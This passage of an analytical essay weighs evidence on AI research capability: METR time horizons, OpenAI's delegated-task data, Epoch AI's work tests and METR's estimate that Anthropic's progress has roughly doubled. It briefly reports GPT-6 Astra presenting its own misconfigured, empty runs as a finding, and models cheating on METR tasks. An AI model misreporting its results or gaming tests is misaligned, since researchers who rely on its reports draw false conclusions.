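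Experts also disagree. On LMCA's scale from 0 to 1, their first ratings of these arguments differed by 0.08 to 0.13 on average from the mean rating they reached after discussion. GPT-5's ratings differed from that mean by 0.17 on average, so a single expert's first ratings can be about three-quarters as far from the group's final view as the model's. With only one grader per task, noise in the grades could easily hide a modest improvement from one model to the next.

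Discussion resolved most of the large disagreements, which came mainly from different interpretations of the texts. The experts had instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Their final ratings were only 0.06 to 0.07 from the average, and just three large disagreements remained. This suggests that experts can measure the quality of an argument if they have enough time.

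The results are still hard to express in a useful unit. METR measures the length of a coding task by timing people who succeed at it. But one researcher may think of a good research direction over lunch while another fails to find one in a year, so human time is a poor measure of how hard that task is. METR's ratings rank models without measuring the distance between them, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from "clearly below the bar" and "borderline above the bar". Lewis sees this problem in all measures of AI ability, which lack a scale with equal steps, but it is severe here.

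Testing whether a model's answers are consistent with each other can reduce the need for graders. A model that gives event A a 30% probability shouldn't give a 40% probability to A and B both happening. A program can detect this error even if nobody knows the true probabilities. Cooper and colleagues built a benchmark of such checks, called ACCoRD. Models generated nearly 14,000 checks, but the overall index uses only the 567 that the researchers approved themselves. A model's answers can also be consistent but wrong.

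Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at UC Berkeley, thinks researchers need to do much more work to understand these abilities fully, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). He supports METR's more creative evaluations. That makes sense even though their results are imprecise, because another hundred coding tasks would give more precise figures but wouldn't show whether a model can choose a good experiment.

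### A lasting gap or a closing lag?

Good judgment might require something that current training can't give models. AI companies could then keep building better engineers that still needed people to choose the direction of research. Or judgment might improve along with general ability but be some way behind coding.

So far, repeated tests suggest that the lag is shrinking. In the 2025 LMCA tests, Cooper and colleagues measured how often models ranked two arguments in the wrong order, with worse mistakes counting more. Random ratings had an error of 0.173. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from August 2024, did only a little better, at 0.146. GPT-5, released a year later, had an error of 0.080.

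Cooper and colleagues found that scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of leveling off. The index combines LMCA, which counts for 60%, with ACCoRD and a decision theory test called DTBench. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, compared with an estimated maximum of about 91. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start reaching LMCA's ceiling around August 2027. METR's ratings for evaluation design have also improved, but two ratings a year apart are much weaker evidence than a series of scores.

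Faisal concludes that AI is improving far more slowly on judgment than on checkable work. That may be true, but these figures can't show it, because an LMCA score has a maximum and can't grow tenfold in a year as a time horizon can. If Lewis is right that steady gains in a test score appear as exponential growth in hours, a straight line on LMCA and an exponential curve on METR's chart could reflect the same rate of progress. Epoch AI is more cautious and warns that the speed-up it found in programming and math may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

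The better argument for a lasting gap is that LMCA tests an easier kind of judgment than research requires, because recognizing a bad argument in a short text is easier than coming up with a good idea. Models might therefore match experts at rating arguments years before they can choose research directions well. DTBench gives some reason to expect such uneven progress. Its multiple-choice questions about decision theory have definite answers, and Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of them right. Yet the best models are still well below the ceiling on LMCA, which covers decision theory among other topics.

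Training could change this. Cooper and colleagues found that a model can rate new arguments fairly accurately when given the rating instructions and a few examples. A company could use such a model as an automatic grader to train judgment with reinforcement learning. The company would have to make sure that the trained model didn't just learn to sound convincing. Language models already sometimes make a correct point and then write something that shows they didn't understand it.

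For tasks like LMCA, where experts can assess a short piece of text and largely agree, a closing lag is the more likely explanation. For the choice of research directions, there is too little evidence to favor either explanation. METR could learn more by having its staff grade a mix of human and model designs without knowing which are which, and repeating this with each new generation of models. If the lag is closing, METR's staff should soon see a model-designed test they want to use, since Opus 5.5 is already close to producing one.

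## Do the test results match performance in real research work?

Agents do worse in real research work than a 27-hour time horizon suggests, and METR found a hint of this in its own tests. Kinniment and colleagues report that agents do somewhat worse on tasks that METR classes as more expensive than others of the same length. Time horizons on these tasks double at a similar rate, but agents' results on them are closer to what OpenAI sees when its staff hand work to agents.

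### Why would cost matter?

METR's formula predicts an agent's success only from the length of a task. If cost also helps predict success, length does not account for everything that makes a task hard.

There are several plausible reasons. A task may be expensive because it needs a rare specialist, and models have probably seen fewer examples of such work in training. A task may also be expensive because it needs a lot of computing power, which limits trial and error. An agent fixing a bug can run the software's tests a hundred times, but an agent with enough computing power for only two training runs has to choose them well. AI companies do a lot of both kinds of expensive work, so more expensive tasks may simply resemble that work more.

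Because the doubling times are similar, the weaker results amount to a fixed delay. If time horizons on costlier tasks were half as long, models would reach any given time horizon 3.6 months later.

### What did OpenAI find?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, describes how the company's researchers use coding agents and where the agents' performance is uneven. The agents do work that someone at the company wants done, which no test can fully imitate.

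In October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Success varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at complex inference coding. Inference code runs a finished model for its users. A program can check much of this code, for example by measuring whether it gives the right output quickly enough. The low success rate suggests that being easy to check doesn't make a task easy for an agent.

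#### Did the models improve, or did staff choose better tasks?

OpenAI's staff decide which tasks to give the agents, and the mix of tasks changed between March and October. The higher success rates could be due to stronger models or to better choices about what to delegate.

A simplified example shows how much the mix of tasks can matter. Suppose agents did only monitoring and inference coding, with October's success rates of 79% and 25% respectively. If monitoring made up 20% of the tasks, agents would succeed 36% of the time overall. If staff raised its share to 60%, overall success would reach 57% with no change in the models. That rise of about 22 points is nearly as large as the one OpenAI saw on two-to-four-hour tasks.

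Delegation can also lower the success rate. As staff come to trust agents, they may give them harder tasks than they would have in March, and the rate would then understate the models' improvement.

The models probably did improve. March's overall success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was 23%, lower than October's rate for inference coding, which was clearly a weak area. Choosing easier tasks can't easily explain this difference, unless agents do even worse at other kinds of work. To separate model improvement from task choice properly, OpenAI could run its March agents on a sample of October's tasks.

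#### Why use agents that fail so often?

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using, because a researcher who runs several at once can discard the bad results and keep the good ones, if telling them apart doesn't take too long. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of a typical day.

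OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the most advanced agents. The question was hypothetical, so the answer is weak evidence about productivity, but it does show that researchers don't regard a 46% success rate as useless.

In interviews, staff still complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from the work on GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's 2026 models. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents.

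### OpenAI's results as a time horizon

METR's formula can turn OpenAI's success rates into a rough time horizon. Rearranged, it reads:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

As before, p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope. For October, the calculation has four steps:

1. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the two-to-four-hour band is about 2.8 hours, and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour band is about 5.7 hours. These lengths are one doubling apart.
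2. The left side of the formula is ln(0.46 / 0.54) ≈ −0.16 for the shorter tasks and ln(0.35 / 0.65) ≈ −0.62 for the longer ones. The drop over one doubling gives a slope of about 0.46.
3. The 50% time horizon is 0.16 / 0.46 ≈ 0.35 doublings below 2.8 hours, or about 2.2 hours.
4. The 80% time horizon is another 1.386 / 0.46 ≈ 3 doublings lower, or about 16 minutes.

The next table gives the results for both months.

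| Month | Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | Implied 50% time horizon | Implied 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% time horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slightly slower than METR's range for its own tasks. But the 80% time horizon hardly changed.

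Two success rates per month are very little data for fitting a curve, and the changing mix of tasks affects every rate. The 80% figures are the least certain because they describe tasks far shorter than those in either band, and so depend heavily on the assumption that success keeps rising along METR's curve as tasks get shorter.

### Are the projections 33 times too high?

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, makes the strongest claim about the gap between tests and real work. He finds that time horizons at an 80% success rate, when projected from general capability scores, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He concludes that real work is much messier than the tests and that AI can handle only much shorter pieces of it.

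Google's data come from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Faisal puts the internal time horizons at about 9 minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure matches the one METR's formula gives for October, so it may rest on much the same extrapolation.

#### What Naam compares

The long time horizons in Naam's comparison are projections, not METR's measurements. Each one uses a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the time horizon METR would find. The ratios of 33 and 41 use projections for the same models that the companies' data cover. Multiplying these ratios by the internal figures gives projected 80% time horizons of roughly 6 to 9 hours.

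Naam also uses a projection of 26.7 hours for the leading models as of September 1. He describes this as 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

METR found that the best public model has a time horizon of 27 hours at a 50% success rate, which implies about 4.5 to 7 hours at an 80% success rate. If Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is an 80% time horizon, like the internal figures he compares it with, it is about four to six times too long. The projections behind his ratios of 33 and 41 are much closer to what METR found.

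The next table replaces the projections with METR's results.

| Comparison | Success rate | On tests | At the company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September projection and OpenAI | 80% | 26.7 hours | 12 minutes | 133 |
| September projection and Google | 80% | 26.7 hours | 9 minutes | 177 |
| METR's best public model and OpenAI | 80% | 4.5 to 7 hours | 16 minutes | 17 to 26 |
| METR's best public model and Google | 80% | 4.5 to 7 hours | 9 minutes | 30 to 47 |
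| METR's best public model and OpenAI | 50% | 27 hours | 2.2 hours | 12 |

Using measurements removes the most extreme ratios, but a large gap remains. The gap is smaller at 50% success, where OpenAI's figure is also more reliable because it is close to the lengths of the tasks in OpenAI's data.

Part of the remaining gap may come from comparing different companies' models. Naam lists the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead, but he has little data to check it because Anthropic hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. General scores can also hide differences in programming ability. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but that Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on software engineering. Projecting from the overall score may therefore overstate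 GPT-6 Astra's ability on METR's tasks, which are mostly software.

METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, only about five times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October data. But cheating made the June estimate unreliable, and the comparison probably understates the gap because OpenAI's staff were likely using stronger models by October.

#### Whose hours?

More importantly, the two sets of hours may refer to different people. METR times newcomers, while The Rundown AI describes OpenAI's tasks as taking researchers two to four hours. If those are OpenAI's own researchers, they already know the company's code, tools and earlier experiments.

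This could account for the whole gap at 50% success. The contractors in METR's March 2025 experiment took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. At those rates, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 2.2 hours would take a newcomer 11 to 40 hours, a range that includes METR's 27 hours.

At 80% success, the same adjustment turns OpenAI's 16 minutes into about 1.3 to 4.8 hours. Only the top of that range overlaps with the 4.5 to 7 hours implied by METR's results, so newcomers' slowness probably isn't the full explanation. The experiment was also very small, and some research tasks depend less on knowing the code.

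The insider's time is the more useful measure for an AI company deciding what to delegate. If its own researcher can do a job in two hours, knowing that a stranger would need three days doesn't help the company much. But METR's measure may be a better guide to what agents could do if companies found a way to give them the researcher's knowledge.

#### Tasks that nobody could finish

Naam says his critics also raise the problem of impossible tasks. METR's original tasks were all possible, but a busy researcher may ask for something that can't work, or forget to give the agent access to a file it needs. Such failures lower the success rate regardless of the model's ability.

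Impossible tasks lower an 80% time horizon most. If more than 20% of delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent couldn't reach 80% success, so it would have no 80% time horizon. If exactly 20% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents would have succeeded at 57.5% of the shorter possible tasks and about 44% of the longer ones. The same calculation as before then gives a 50% time horizon of 4.1 hours instead of 2.2, and an 80% time horizon of 44 minutes instead of 16.

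The true share of impossible tasks could be much lower than 20%. People who run a company also care about how often delegated work gets done, even when it fails because the request was flawed. But a skilled employee usually notices a flawed request and asks about it, which an agent working unaided may not do.

#### Is the gap growing?

Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the projections did. OpenAI's success rates for March and October imply that the 80% time horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16, which is consistent with Naam's argument.

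The 50% time horizon, however, grew at close to METR's rate. Agents got much better at tasks they used to fail but did not become dependable on short ones. One possible reason is that staff changed what they delegated. Another is that many failures, such as misunderstanding a vague request, have little to do with a task's length. METR has found similar trends at both success rates on its own tasks, which have complete instructions.

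METR's result on costlier tasks addresses only part of Naam's criticism. It shows that METR's measurements, unlike the projections, already include work on which agents do worse. The similar doubling times are also some evidence against slower growth on harder-to-automate work. But agents doing "somewhat worse" can't explain a 12-fold gap, let alone a 33-fold one. The difference between newcomers and insiders explains more of the gap.

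Naam is right that a 27-hour time horizon doesn't mean an agent will reliably finish 27-hour jobs at an AI company. He is less convincing on the pace of progress, because his argument depends on 80% time horizons, the least reliable figures available. He also compares the companies' data with the forecast in AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and finds the forecast 111 and 114 times too high. That counts against the scenario, but METR never measured those time horizons.

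### Can models do Epoch AI's work?

Epoch AI has tried to measure real work more directly by giving models tasks its own employees do. In November, it tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the standard it sets for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the test, which covered five categories of Epoch AI's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Models have to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch AI grades each task against a rubric, a list of requirements that it would also apply to a person's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

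In that October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. If a person had submitted any of the work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for changes.

A model can meet most of a task's requirements and still rarely produce acceptable work. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently. Its chance of meeting all ten is 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3%. If each chance rose to 95%, the model would meet all ten about 60% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows why acceptable work could remain rare for a long time and then quickly become common.

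Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that requires judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. When Epoch AI asked for a graphic and provided many examples of its house style, Fable 5.1 crammed in too much information, while an Epoch AI designer produced a clean, simple chart.

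GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake while running a pilot experiment on other models. It set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check that the experiment had run and produced a report could easily have missed this mistake, but a researcher who relied on the report would have drawn a false conclusion.

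This test is a useful complement to METR's because people who need the work set the standard. But it covers one small research organization, and an average rubric score can't be converted into hours. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since models may be meeting the easier requirements.

Epoch AI also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. The finding that no model met the employee standard therefore covers only the remaining tasks and doesn't show how much of Epoch AI's work models can do. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried to automate his job, and AI failed every task he gave it. He expected that to change by the end of the decade.

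### Are METR's tasks too clean?

This evidence bears on an older objection to METR's chart, that its tasks are tidier than real jobs. Naam calls this selection bias. Researchers who need a program to judge success or failure will choose tasks with clear answers, which leave out much of the mess of real work, even in computer science.

The objection matters because people use the chart to make much broader claims. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople share it online, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of people who work with information. A measurement of mostly software tasks can't support that claim on its own. When METR applied its method to other kinds of work, it found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models had trouble seeing what was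 on it.

METR largely accepts the objection. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR has published notes on the limits of time horizons and is studying how success on tests translates into real-world effects. It also added judgment tasks to its November tests. Despite his criticism, Naam credits METR with understanding the gap and working to improve its tests.

Some clean tasks are still worth keeping because they measure progress better than delegated work does, even though delegated work is a better measure of how useful agents are now. METR can give the same tasks to old and new models, so it can attribute a change in success to the models and the scaffolds they run in. OpenAI can't easily tell how much of its agents' improvement on delegated work came from better models and how much came from better delegation.

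METR and an AI company could connect test results to real research work by choosing a sample of real tasks that the company's staff had delegated. They would time insiders and newcomers on these tasks and give the same tasks to several generations of agents. The results would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of people and how much from the messiness of the work. Confidentiality would be the main obstacle, because the newcomers would need to see the company's code.

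## What do these results say about AI speeding up AI research?

Agents that can do more AI R&D tasks don't automatically speed up AI progress, because a lot has to happen between an agent finishing a task and a company producing better models sooner.

### From finished tasks to faster progress

The steps are roughly these:

1. A model can do tasks that researchers need done.
2. Researchers give it those tasks, and checking its work takes less time than they save.
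3. Researchers get more done overall, counting the parts of their job that the model can't do. This gain is the uplift.
4. The extra work leads to more discoveries. Researchers have to test most ideas in experiments, so a shortage of computing power can limit this step.
5. The discoveries speed up AI progress as a whole, which also depends on how quickly companies increase the computing power they use for training.

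A speedup in coding usually leads to a smaller speedup in AI progress. In an invented example, researchers spend half their time coding, and agents make the coding five times as fast. Ten hours of work then takes six, an uplift of 1.67. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, research effort rises by a factor of 1.29, the square root of 1.67. If better algorithms account for half of AI progress and more training compute for the other half, overall progress is only about 15% faster. Researchers could gain more by choosing projects that need more code.

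METR's November 20 results cover the first step, and OpenAI's success rates on delegated work cover part of the second. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody knows how directly better test scores turn into productivity, and that most tests cover software engineering and not the choice of research ideas. METR made similar complaints in July, noting that most AI R&D tests report either no human baseline or only one at 8 or 40 hours, and that the problems they set are often unlike the research done at leading companies.

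METR's expenditure horizon is slightly more informative here because it includes the cost of experiments. After spending more than $10,000 on agents attempting the NanoGPT speedrun, METR estimated an expenditure horizon of $0 to $3,000, so those agents were good value only for small amounts of research, if at all.

### How much faster do researchers work?

The obvious way to measure uplift is to have people do some tasks with AI and others without it. METR did this with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and found that AI tools slowed them down by 20%. It began a larger experiment that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the new data were unreliable.

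The main problem was that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so their absence makes the measured uplift too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up. And METR couldn't reliably measure how long developers spent on each task when they ran several agents at once.

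METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30, describes a pilot that avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training.

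People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This comparison measures the performance of a person and a model working together, which METR's usual tests can't measure.

The 1.8 figure is the speedup from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6, not the total speedup from AI. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast at this task as they were without AI, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. The result also comes from one optimization task with quick feedback, the kind of work models do best. More participants would make the figure more precise for this task but wouldn't show whether it applies to other tasks.

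Even if the 1.8 figure applied to everything researchers do, AI progress would be about 17% faster under the assumptions in the coding example. METR found a much larger change in its assessment of Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In this study, METR instead started by measuring how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, then tried to work out how much of the change was due to AI.

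According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

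The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that AECI contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's index, which depends more on advanced math. If so, AECI is the better guide to AI R&D.

METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR thinks the pace has roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

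The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later speedup, or because its models are less tuned to standard tests than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so the speedup must come largely from people working with AI.

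Outsiders can examine the evidence for a faster pace much more easily than the evidence that AI caused it. METR published its analysis of AECI, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, so readers have to trust METR on this point. They have some reason to, since METR disclosed unflattering facts about the project. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

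AECI has the same weakness as time horizons, because it mostly covers well-specified tasks. METR is uncertain about AECI's link to broader real-world ability. Anthropic's models are also running out of test questions they can't answer.

The estimate bears on the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Models reach it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's interval extends well below and well above two, so the AECI scores can't show whether the threshold has been met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but said those models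 might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### One jump or a lasting change of pace?

The results from public models alone are consistent with a less dramatic interpretation. Anthropic's scores jumped when it introduced Mythos, a new line of models, but may have risen at about the same rate before and after the jump.

A lasting speedup and a one-time jump can look alike for a while. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index normally rises 15 points a year but gains 30 in a year when a company releases an unusually good model. The next year, it should gain another 30 points if the pace has doubled, but only 15 if the extra 15 points were a one-time jump.

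METR responds by adding scores from models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks these results rule out a jump in scores without a change in the pace of improvement, because scores kept rising quickly after the jump. Including the newest internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A jump could still explain part of the acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. Because researchers would need time to learn to use a better model, dprkay also tried starting the faster pace ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, which raised the figure to 1.69. The recent trend was still steep without the Mythos models, although this may be partly because Anthropic trained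 its other models on Mythos's output.

These fits use very few models, and dprkay suspects that two of the internal ones are different versions of models that Anthropic released. If so, they add little evidence about the trend. Still, the internal scores are hard to explain without some increase in the pace of progress.

That increase may have little to do with AI doing research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024 and now covers METR's assessment, compares Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If reasoning had caused one doubling and coding agents another, the leading models should now be improving at four times the original pace, but each company sped up only once. Anthropic may have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning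 later than OpenAI did.

This is a good explanation for how Anthropic's acceleration began. It fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, and it could help explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. It is a less convincing explanation for why progress is still fast, because METR had evidence on that question that nostalgebraist could not see.

METR's time horizons for public models don't settle whether AI is speeding up AI research either, since they show no clear sign of a further speedup in 2026. If AI is now driving progress, the pace should keep increasing as the models improve, whereas a late gain from reinforcement learning would more likely leave the pace level or let it fall. The next year of scores should therefore be much more informative than the last.

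### How much extra labor would this take?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have made the researchers there much more than twice as fast. Cotra showed why with a calculation published the day after METR's assessment.

She starts with two sources of progress, better algorithms and more training compute. Let *a* be the share of the old pace that came from algorithms. If algorithmic progress becomes *m* times as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, the new overall pace is

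a × m + (1 − a)

times the old one. Setting this equal to 2 gives m = 1 + 1/a. Cotra's figure is that algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which corresponds to algorithms having produced between two-thirds and half of the old progress. She then widens the range to 2 to 3, since nobody knows exactly how large the speedup is or how much AI contributed.

Algorithmic progress in turn depends on labor and on computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

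R = L^½ × C^½

R is research effort, L is labor and C is computing power for experiments. The equal exponents mean that labor and computing power count equally. If C stays on its old path, doubling R requires four times the labor, because √4 = 2, and tripling R requires nine times the labor. This gives Cotra's range of 4 to 9.

Cotra also expects each new discovery to take more work when progress speeds up, because researchers use up the easy ones sooner. She therefore thinks the necessary uplift may be around 10 after several months at the faster pace, though she considers this very uncertain.

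A tenfold uplift means that researchers accomplish as much as if they could think, read, type and hold meetings ten times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration". It differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because people in large teams slow each other down.

#### What if the assumptions are wrong?

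The answer depends heavily on METR's estimate of the overall pace. The next table repeats the first two steps for several values of that estimate, with algorithms again assumed to account for half to two-thirds of the old progress. It leaves out Cotra's adjustment for harder discoveries and treats the whole speedup as caused by AI.

| Overall pace compared with before | Necessary pace of algorithmic progress | Necessary labor |
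|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.4 to 2.8 times | 5.5 to 7.8 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

The low estimates don't require an extraordinary increase in researchers' output. If the true speedup is 1.4, researchers need only about three times their old output. If it is 1.9 but AI caused only 80% of the extra speed, the required output falls to between 4.3 and 6 times the old level.

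The equal weights also affect how much labor is needed. If labor had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, doubling algorithmic progress would take 2.7 times the labor, and tripling it would take 4.8 times. With an exponent of 0.3, the same gains would take 10 and 39 times the labor. Faster hiring or faster growth in computing power for experiments would reduce how much AI has to contribute. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor.

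The Cobb-Douglas formula also assumes that enough labor can always make up for a lack of computing power, which may be false. If research effort were instead the harmonic mean of labor (L) and computing power (C), 2 / (1/L + 1/C), and C stayed at 1, effort could never reach 2 even with unlimited labor. No amount of AI help would then double algorithmic progress.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's results count against such a strict limit, because Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute. But computing power could still cap progress at several times today's pace. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

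#### Is a tenfold uplift believable?

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. But such reports are weak evidence, because people have trouble imagining how long months of work would have taken without AI and may be thinking of the tasks where it helps most.

Anthropic's code output gives a more concrete indication. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors added eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. In a METR note, Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. This result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, but AI-written code may be longer or worse. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

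Redwood Research's post responded to an earlier claim of a fourfold uplift and called even that very unlikely. METR's assessment makes a large uplift more plausible than it was then. The evidence for an uplift above twofold is fairly good, but the evidence for a tenfold uplift comes almost entirely from Cotra's calculation and the staff's impressions.

### OpenAI's pretraining data

Another sign of faster progress comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI published data on 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, and METR analyzed the data on November 24.

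The data show how well each model predicts pieces of text, called tokens, that it hasn't seen in training. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its log-perplexity is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Lower log-perplexity is better, and perfect predictions would score 0. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and a coauthor, 2026) found that this number fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI makes what used to be a year's improvement in less than two months.

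This kind of measure, called loss, can reveal progress that task tests miss. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A task test measures the finished agent, so it can't show which stage of training improved. Loss also needs no human baselines, and agents can't improve it by cheating on a task. But it leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds, including much of what makes models good at coding.

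As with other scores, equal steps in log-perplexity needn't represent equal gains in ability, so a sevenfold change in how fast it falls doesn't mean that AI research is going seven times as fast. The break also has an ordinary explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Spud, a model from around March 2026, then combined two years of research in one release. Large training runs take three or four months by outside estimates, so OpenAI had time to follow Spud with another scale-up or two. On this account, human researchers did most of the work and the results all arrived at once.

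gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have included it as the explanation to beat. That is fair, because Spud's timing matches the break and the explanation requires no uplift from AI.

Tests of finished models also show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor MCI, which METR used in its November 20 report, departs from its trend in this way. In a December 5 research note, METR suggested that models may differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. If so, a model could become much better at predicting the next token without improving as much at writing long solutions. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its research notes get less review than its research reports.

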